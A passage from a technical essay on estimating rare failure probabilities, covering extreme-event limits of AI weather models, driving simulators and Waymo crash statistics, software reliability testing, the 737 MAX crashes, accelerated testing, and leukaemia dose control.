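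They also applied the method to an automated car reacting to another car that cuts in ahead of it, with disturbances fitted to 12,304 recorded lane changes. Allowing for the error in the fit raised the upper limit on the crash probability by about half. Running more simulations narrowed the usual interval but not the wider one that allows for this error.

Even the wider interval is valid only if the engineer has chosen the right family of curves. Ten thousand records from a normal distribution are enough to estimate the chance of exceeding 5 to within about 20 percent, although such a sample will almost never contain a value above 5. The estimate is this accurate only because the engineer knows the tail is normal.

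In driving, large departures from a vehicle's predicted acceleration are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration from its recent motion. They compared the predictions with recordings of human and automated driving from the United States, Europe and China. Accelerations more than five predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean were, on average, about 71,000 times as common as under a bell curve.

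The bell curve clearly fails, but some of the factor of 71,000 must come from poor predictions of the mean or the spread, not from the curve's shape. No distribution can have more than 4 percent of its values beyond five true standard deviations from the mean, yet the curve that Chen, Huang and colleagues fitted to one set of automated vehicles implies that about 21 percent lie beyond five predicted standard deviations.

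### A weather model trained without strong storms

Errors in the dynamics are harder to measure, because measuring them requires knowing what would have happened in conditions that the simulator's makers had no data for. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such conditions by withholding training data from FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the world's weather in six-hour steps. FourCastNet normally learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

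Tropical cyclones with lower central pressure are stronger. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly those containing a storm of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they made another training set by deleting the same number of samples at random while keeping all the strong storms. A third set omitted strong storms only in the western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data.

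The test cases were 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained on all the data, and those trained with random deletions, forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well but underestimated it somewhat. The networks trained without strong storms did not forecast it well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts had the storm weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with the pressure staying above 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range they had been trained on. A few forecasts reached 970 hectopascals, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

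The networks trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. An engineer who tested them only under those conditions would have missed the problem and approved them.

The networks could learn from strong storms in other ocean basins. When the training data lacked strong storms from only one basin, the networks forecast at least some strengthening in every test storm there, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms they did about as well as the networks trained on full data. But the deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, which remained in every training set, didn't help. Their energy comes from a different process than in tropical storms, and their winds relate differently to their pressure.

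### Later evidence from weather and climate models

FourCastNet is an early model of its kind, and removing all major storms from the training data is an extreme case. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three newer networks without removing any training data. They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a location set a record for that calendar month since 1979. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can break records at many neighboring points.

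Over all land weather in 2020, the neural networks mostly had smaller errors than the leading physics-based model, but the physics-based model was better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The physics-based model also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less, presumably because its equations still apply in conditions that nobody has recorded.

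However, a network can sometimes forecast an event that exceeds any local example in its training data. In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours, while the maximum for that area in the training data was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two of three networks had forecast more than 50 millimeters five days ahead. Tests suggested that the networks had learned from similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, which had brought as much rain or more. The researchers found no evidence that the networks had learned from weaker storms near Dubai. Whether an event is rare only in one place or has never happened anywhere therefore matters for a simulator of this kind.

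The newest networks produce a range of possible forecasts rather than a single one, and some predict cyclones' paths very well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that one of these, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the leading physics-based system for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, though it still tended to underestimate peak winds. It could predict positions well because large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are not rare.

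More suitable data can reduce the weakness in forecasting intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network that was trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database and forecast intensity better than specialized physics-based models. Cyclones have many records, though, so this approach offers less to an engineer who has no database of the failures in question.

A city sizing its drains needs to know how often extreme rain falls over centuries. Fast neural networks can simulate such periods with little computation. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, analyzed 10,560 simulated years and found extremes beyond any in the training data. They stress that their estimates of real extremes depend on the network mimicking real weather well. Sun and colleagues suspect that, however many years a network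 simulates, the length of the real record will still limit how accurately it can estimate the frequency of storms stronger than any in its training data.

A simulator trained on another simulator's output reproduces its errors. In *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, Zhang (2026) found that networks trained on SHiELD, a physics-based climate model, reproduced its excess of hot days. They also introduced a new error in summer, when the correlation between land temperatures on different days fell too quickly, dropping below 0.1 within 8 days, compared with 12 in SHiELD. A network can therefore produce about the right number of hot days and still make long heatwaves too rare.

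### Simulated and recorded crashes

Road traffic allows a more direct comparison, because the police record crashes. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated the morning peak hour at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They ran the simulation five times at each junction with each of two models of driver behavior, a standard one based on simple rules and a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They then compared the results with police-recorded crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023.

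Liu and colleagues predicted crash rates in two ways. First, they found simulated near misses, measured how many seconds each pair of vehicles was from colliding, and extrapolated statistically from those times to zero. This gave rates in line with the police records for the neural network, but no meaningful rates for the rule-based model. They attribute the rule-based model's failure to not having calibrated it to these junctions. Second, they counted the crashes in the neural network's simulation, but this predicted the real rates poorly. They conclude that such networks can generate realistic near misses but not yet realistic crashes, which are extremely rare in the driving data used for training.

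The comparison is limited by both the small number of recorded crashes and the short simulation time. A junction with six recorded crashes in three years has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 4.4 crashes a year, so predictions that differ by a factor of six could both agree with the record. Five simulated hours are far too few to estimate a crash rate by counting crashes. If a junction really has two crashes a year, a perfect simulator would nearly always produce none in five hours, while a single crash would imply about 1,750 a year. The poor result from counting crashes is therefore weaker evidence against the network than it first appears. The good result from near misses is encouraging, but it comes from only five junctions.

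### Rare events on request

Developers of automated cars now use learned simulators to create events that their cars have never encountered. Waymo (2026) announced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. An engineer can describe a scene in words, and the simulator produces matching camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a truck facing the wrong way.

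The company calls the simulations hyper-realistic and says they prepare its cars for rare situations. It supports these claims with demonstrations but offers no measurements of whether a car behaves the same way in generated and real scenes. Even perfectly realistic scenes would not show how often failures happen, because an engineer can request a scene with an elephant without learning how often cars encounter one. Such a simulator makes it much easier to add a missing cause of failure, but only if somebody thinks of it.

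Other developers aim for realistic frequencies. *TeraSim* (2025) argues that its estimates of crash rates are unbiased because its simulated traffic matches the statistics of natural driving. This is true only if the simulated traffic also matches reality in the moments before a crash, and the driving data contain few such moments.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) measures how closely simulated crashes match real ones. Its generator, CrashSim, matched the real proportions of 16 crash types more closely than competing methods did, as well as the timing and force of drivers' braking. But CrashSim uses real crash statistics as an input, so the agreement on crash types partly reflects that input. A realistic mix of crashes also doesn't establish the number of crashes per mile.

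### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Suppose that, after all this work, a simulator puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because it is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

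P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An argument might put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the calculated figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

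A flaw rate of one in a thousand is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff give the wrong dose for 1 to 2 percent of the drugs they administer, even though lives are at stake. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because their model left out lithium-7 reactions that supplied most of the energy, even though they understood the underlying physics.

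Some people have feared that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis has about a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error, which is over a million times the calculated risk.

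The analysis was flawed because it took the survival of the Earth and other bodies, despite constant natural collisions, as evidence of safety, when nobody would be alive to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected upper limit on the risk, however, was below one in a trillion per year.

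The weak point in this reasoning is that P(X | not A) is usually a guess. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the number is very hard to estimate. They also consider the objection that an error could just as well mean the true risk is lower, and reply that when a calculated probability is already tiny, nearly any other value would be higher. Their argument is a strong reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion figure, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses the argument against a physicist's remark that a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider had a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, a figure that no human calculation is reliable enough to justify.

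Engineers can use real trials to limit P(X | not A), the probability of failure if the simulator is wrong, whereas physicists assessing the risk of the end of the world cannot. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials in representative conditions put the failure probability below about one in a thousand, whether or not the simulator is right. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator is badly wrong, a rough ceiling on the overall probability is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the simulator's estimate of one in a billion. For a failure with a loss of one million, the simulator's estimate adds 0.1 to the CVaR at α = 0.01, and the ceiling adds 1,000. The choice of policy could then depend almost entirely on how much the engineer trusts the simulator.

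### Independent models, worst-case bounds and recalibration

Ord and colleagues recommend supporting an argument with others that don't share its assumptions. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider does this with three arguments about black holes. The first is that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, they couldn't lose their electric charge, which a black hole would have to do to be dangerous. The third is that if both of those claims were wrong, black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

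The benefit of using several simulators depends on their errors being independent. If two simulators each have a 1 percent chance of missing an important failure, and their errors are independent, both miss it one time in 10,000. If half of each simulator's chance of error comes from the same faulty rainfall record, both miss it at least one time in 200. Zhang and colleagues found that the weather networks they tested tended to make errors on the same records, possibly because they were trained on the same data. Agreement among such models is weak evidence that any of them is right.

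Another reply is to replace the single fitted distribution with a set of plausible ones and design for the worst of them. The result depends heavily on which distributions are in the set. In the example with a threshold of 4, if the engineer knows that the disturbance is normal with a standard deviation between 1 and 1.1, the worst failure probability is 14 in 100,000. Suppose instead that the engineer allows distributions of any shape, provided their KL divergence from the standard normal is no larger than that of the normal with standard deviation 1.1. The worst failure probability is then about 280 in 100,000, because the set includes distributions that move probability from harmless values to just beyond the threshold. Data can narrow the set, but if the engineer assumes nothing about shape, 10,000 records with no value above 4 are still consistent with a failure probability of up to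 about 30 in 100,000, by the rule of three.

CVaR already contains a bound of this kind. The CVaR at level α equals the highest average cost under any distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it is in the model. Minimizing CVaR at α = 0.01 therefore protects the average cost against storms being up to 100 times as common as in the model. But if the model doesn't include blocked outlets, their probability is zero under every distribution this bound allows, and the same is true of the KL set.

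Robust control designs for the worst disturbance within fixed bounds. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman consider it suitable when engineers can determine the bounds with enough certainty, the bounds don't change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy isn't too cautious to use. They note its great success in aerospace. The same conditions apply to a set of distributions, and for rare disturbances the hardest condition to meet is determining that set with enough certainty.

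Recalibration adjusts a simulator to match records of real failures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives every simulated driver some probability of temporarily failing to notice other vehicles, traffic lights or signs. It adjusts these probabilities until the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes match several years of records from Michigan. A follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), describes the calculation, which uses a table of how much each human error contributes to each type of crash. An optimizer scales the errors to minimize the total difference between simulated and recorded crash frequencies.

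Where crash records exist, a simulator's crash rate can be adjusted to match them, but the match is then no longer an independent test of the simulator. The adjustment can also be very large. Chen, Huang and colleagues mention an earlier simulator whose collision rates were reasonable only after a correction of several orders of magnitude, so the realistic rate came from the correction rather than the simulated driving.

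A simulator can match the real number of crashes and still get their causes wrong. Suppose that drivers rear-end the car in front either because they aren't looking or because they misjudge its speed. A simulator with too much of one error and too little of the other can still produce the right total. This matters once an automated car joins the traffic. By braking earlier and more gently, the car might prevent many crashes caused by misjudged speed but hardly any caused by a driver who isn't looking. The simulator would then give the wrong estimate of how many crashes the car prevents.

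## Physical tests and operating records

Physical tests can reveal causes of failure that a simulator leaves out, because they use the actual pumps, brakes, sensors and software, with their friction, wear and manufacturing defects. For example, a blocked outlet can make a real storm drain fail even if nobody put blockages into the simulator.

Physical tests are also slow and sometimes destructive, so engineers can run only a few. A crash test takes months to prepare and destroys the car. If ten such tests all succeed, the engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure probability is below 26 percent. The engineer also has to choose the test conditions. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock pointed out that choosing them is manageable for an airbag, because a laboratory can reproduce the relevant temperatures and impacts. It is much harder for a self-driving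 car, which has to cope with traffic. An operating record avoids this problem because ordinary use produces disturbances at their natural frequencies, but failures in ordinary use can harm the public.

### A billion hours without a failure

Regulators commonly require that a critical aircraft system have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in that system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

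In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such reliability by testing. Software doesn't wear out. It fails when an input exposes a mistake that was there from the start. If a program receives K inputs an hour and each has a probability p of exposing a mistake, the probability of a failure within t hours is

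1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

For example, a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight needs an average time to failure of at least 10 billion hours. This is stricter than one failure per billion hours. Testing several copies at once divides the expected wait for a failure by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
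|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that budgets rarely allow more than 10 copies. Even the test times in the table are optimistic, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. For the more common requirement of one failure per billion hours, the times are a tenth as long, but still impractical.

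Littlewood and Strigini explain that when engineers fix bugs as they appear, each later fix takes longer to reach and achieves less, because frequent bugs appear first. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

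Redundancy protects against software failures less than it would if the redundant programs failed independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the computer follows the majority. If the failures were independent, two or more versions would fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. One reason is that inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

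Testing can't rule out such joint failures either. Suppose that each version fails once in 10,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what somebody with no prior knowledge should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. In their Bayesian analysis, the probability that it runs for another t hours without one is

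t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program has an even chance of lasting as long again, and a 9 percent chance of lasting ten times as long. Greater confidence requires prior knowledge, such as the developer's past success. But even if a development method has met its target in all five previous projects, the same kind of analysis gives a one-in-seven chance that it will miss the target in the sixth.

Computers have since made longer tests possible. Ten thousand emulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete 10 billion hours in 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this progress but point out that the results are then only as trustworthy as the test equipment. The inputs have to resemble those of real flights, and the program that judges the outputs has to be right. If its writers misunderstood the requirements in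 the same way as the writers of the flight software, the program will approve every run, no matter how many there are.

### How many miles of driving

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how many miles a self-driving fleet would have to drive to meet each of three standards of proof at 95 percent confidence.

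| What the miles must show | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million is the rule of three: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, and at the human rate it would take 8.8 billion miles for that many to occur. To show that the fleet is safer than human drivers, the number of miles n must satisfy

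n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's. The 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, and the 0.842 gives the fleet an 80 percent chance of passing if it really is safer. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very hard to prove. If the fleet is only 5 percent safer, n is 215 billion.

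Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. It would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. They concluded that developers can't use test driving alone to show before release that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

The conclusion holds for testing before release, but a company can also put cars into service and count the deaths afterwards. A large improvement is much easier to prove than a 20 percent one. If a fleet's death rate were 80 percent below the human rate, there would be an 87 percent chance of proving it safer within about 580 million miles. That figure comes from an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths.

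### What the driverless record can resolve

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), the total nine months earlier was less than half that. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

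| Crashes involving | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo's crash counts include crashes that were not its cars' fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records, and Waymo raises the injury figure because the US road safety agency estimates that police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes. That correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

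Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to matter. The 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent if the human rate is treated as known. The data are therefore enough to show that these cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

The data can't yet show whether Waymo has a lower death rate than human drivers, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Counting that crash, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, compared with the human rate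 of 1.09. Even without it, the upper limit would be 1.10. The national rate is only a rough comparison because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and includes freeways.

Another death came after the June cutoff. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an unoccupied Waymo. It seems fair to count such cases against the car, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

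The improvement also varies by type of crash. Airbag deployments fell by 95 percent in collisions at intersections but by only 41 percent in rear-end collisions. Head-on collisions led to 9 deployments, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has too few miles on them, and the cities in its data get hardly any snow.

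### The curse of rarity

Rare failures are also hard to learn from. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly calculating a *gradient* from a batch of data. The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the network's settings to improve its performance. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng analyzed the case where only rare, dangerous moments contain useful information about that direction, while the gradients from ordinary driving average out to zero.

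Liu and Feng prove that if a fraction p of the data comes from dangerous moments, a gradient calculated from all the data has at least 1/p times the variance of one that sets the contribution of ordinary moments to zero. If one moment of driving in a million is dangerous, including the ordinary moments makes the variance at least a million times larger. The proof assumes that individual gradients are about as large in ordinary moments as in dangerous ones. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's settings are still close to random.

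Ignoring ordinary moments reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The average gradient also shrinks in proportion to p, because fewer moments contribute to it. Under the same assumptions, the number of samples needed to keep the relative error constant is proportional to 1/p² with all the data and to 1/p with only the dangerous moments. Using only the dangerous moments therefore still takes as many samples as estimating a failure probability with plain Monte Carlo, and the developer has to know which moments are dangerous. Liu and Feng (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, add that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what prevented a crash.

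As a self-driving car becomes safer, it has fewer dangerous moments to learn from, so improving it further becomes harder. Waymo's results suggest that this slows progress but doesn't stop it well short of human performance, as some people had feared. Developers can selectively collect data on dangerous moments, simulate them, or use models that generalize better from few examples.

### When the system or its surroundings change

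Waymo changed its software and hardware many times over the 271 million miles, so adding them up treats different systems as one. The company pools all the versions because splitting the data would make the comparisons less precise. The pooled data measure how safe the service has been so far, but a passenger cares more about the version now on the road. If that version has driven 50 million miles without a fatal crash, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human death rate.

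Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how much worse that fault could be than the old one. It seems reasonable to carry over some confidence from earlier versions, since most updates are meant to fix problems. But to be confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old, engineers need either a long run without failures or a good argument that the change can't affect anything else.

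Expansion to new places causes a similar problem. Waymo (2026) included Atlanta in its analysis for the first time in June. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious crash, so it reports a 100 percent reduction compared with human drivers. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, but they would have none about 15 percent of the time by chance. The Atlanta record is therefore weak evidence by itself, and most of the evidence that the cars are safe there comes from other cities. Crash risk varies widely among those cities. On the roads Waymo uses, the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

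Cars that run the same software share its faults. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 occasions during the 2025–26 school year when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Television news had shown another case in Atlanta. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update the software responsible, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The district then reported more incidents in January. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that in one of these, a person in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt and the car then drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

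Passing a stopped bus appears in the injury figures only if the car hits somebody. A fleet could therefore repeatedly put children at risk this way and still have an excellent injury record. The 19 incidents also aren't 19 independent failures, because much of the risk came from a shared fault.

Shared faults matter especially to a risk-averse designer because they can make the worst outcomes far worse without changing the average. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. The fleet averages one failure a year whether the cars fail independently or all fail together because of one software fault, but the CVaR at α = 0.001 is about 6 failures in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Several years of records with no failures would be unsurprising in the second case, and would make the fleet look safer than one whose cars fail independently.

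### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic system, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive telling crews how to recognize the problem and switch off the motor that MCAS used. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

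Within weeks of the crash, an FAA risk analysis estimated that the worldwide fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS was not corrected, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). If the fleet consisted of 4,800 aircraft that each flew for 30 years, that would be about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were flying over the next few months, so on this estimate the chance of another crash before mid-March was below 2 percent, even without the directive.

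The operating record suggested a much higher risk than the FAA had estimated. Before the Lion Air crash, airlines had flown fewer than 300 of the aircraft for at most 17 months, or under 430 aircraft-years. One crash in that time is more than 20 times the rate implied by the FAA's estimate. A single crash is weak evidence about a rate, because it could have been an unlucky early accident. But anyone who relied on the FAA's lower figure had to trust the assumptions behind it more than the operating record.

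In a 2019 report on the safety assessment of the 737 MAX, the NTSB found that Boeing had assumed crews would quickly recognize and correct an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing had tested this with pilots in a simulator, but it reproduced only the nose-down movement and not the sensor failure that would cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't face the many alarms that such a failure sets off in a real cockpit.

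On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sequence, killing 157 people. Two days later the FAA still said its review showed "no systemic performance issues". It grounded the aircraft the next day, after new satellite and wreckage evidence pointed to similarities between the two crashes. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes had been high enough to justify changing the software, but spreading the predicted crashes evenly over decades made waiting a few months for the change look like a small risk.

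### Accelerated testing

Engineers often can't wait for failures to happen under ordinary conditions, so they raise the temperature, voltage or load until parts fail sooner. Kalra and Paddock list such *accelerated testing* among the methods that could supplement test driving. The engineer then needs a model to convert the results back to ordinary use. For electronic parts that fail through a chemical or physical process driven by heat, the usual choice is the Arrhenius model:

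acceleration factor = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T_use and T_test are the temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process depends on temperature. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, an hour at 125°C is equivalent to about 78 hours at 55°C. If 100 parts each last 1,000 hours at 125°C without a failure, the test is equivalent to 7.8 million hours of ordinary use at 55°C. By the rule of three, the failure rate in ordinary use is then below about 4 per 10 million hours.

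The limit on the failure rate depends heavily on E. If E is really 0.5, the acceleration factor is 22 and the limit is more than three times as high. If E is 0.9, the factor is about 270. Engineers can estimate E by testing at several high temperatures, but they still have to assume that the same process causes failures at ordinary temperatures. A part might also fail in service through corrosion or vibration. Hours in a hot oven would barely affect these processes, so even a test of thousands of parts would provide almost no information about the failures they cause.

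Software reliability is harder to judge from stress tests than the strength of a physical structure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a mechanical engineer can build a beam to carry more than its expected load, because a beam that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one. Software can handle a million difficult inputs and still fail on an easy one, so there may be no measure of stress that connects a harsh test to ordinary use. They regard software stress testing as a way to find bugs rather than to measure reliability.

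Butler and Finelli consider a different kind of acceleration, in which the engineer feeds inputs to the program faster than they would arrive in service. This requires no model of stress, because the inputs don't change. If a program receives one input an hour and can process it in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing in their example fall to 32. With one input a month, they fall to 16 days. But a flight-control program receives about ten inputs a second and uses much of its computer's capacity, so feeding it inputs faster on the same hardware would save little time.

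Accelerated testing, like importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. Importance sampling changes only how often each disturbance occurs, so an engineer who knows the ordinary distribution can calculate the correcting weights exactly. Accelerated testing puts the system under conditions that may never occur in service, and its correction, the acceleration factor, comes from a theory of how the system fails. That theory could be wrong in ways that the accelerated test can't reveal.

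The Michigan track tests with virtual traffic count as importance sampling because they made rare encounters more common without making any single encounter harsher than it could be on a real road. The weights that correct for the extra encounters depend on how often human drivers cause them. An operating record much too short to contain enough crashes can still supply those frequencies, because counting drivers who run red lights takes far fewer miles than counting the deaths they cause.

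## Clinical trials and the treatment of individual patients

Doctors can't repeat a treatment thousands of times on one patient to see how often it goes wrong. In the leukaemia example from *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, collecting many identically distributed blood samples (samples from the same probability distribution) from one patient is impractical because it is inconvenient, uncomfortable and costly. Even many more samples would reveal little about rare harm, mainly because patients differ and treatment changes them.

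### Leukaemia treatment as a control problem

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer, fills the bone marrow with malignant white blood cells. Treatment begins with about six months of intensive chemotherapy, which aims to reduce these cells to a level that tests can't detect. Milder maintenance therapy, with daily oral 6-mercaptopurine and weekly oral methotrexate, then continues until two to three years after the disease began. These drugs attack the remaining leukaemia cells, and too low a dose can let the disease return. But they also suppress the healthy marrow that makes neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, so too high a dose can lead to a dangerous infection.

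Since doctors can't measure the remaining leukaemia cells, they adjust the dose by the blood count. *Model-Based Simulation of Maintenance Therapy of Childhood Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (Jost, Zierk and colleagues, 2020) uses a target range of 0.5 to 2 billion neutrophils per litre. Counts below 0.5 indicate excessive suppression, and patients with counts below 2 have fewer relapses.

In control theory terms, the blood counts are the observed part of the state and the dose is the action. The disturbances include infections and changes in how the body handles the drugs, and the rare costs are severe toxicity and relapse. The policy can be a written rule. *Clinical characteristics and risk factors of acute lymphoblastic leukemia in children* describes a protocol in which a child whose counts fall too low stops the drugs until the counts recover, then resumes at a dose 20 percent lower.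 If the white-cell count is too high in three weeks out of eight, the dose rises by 20 percent.

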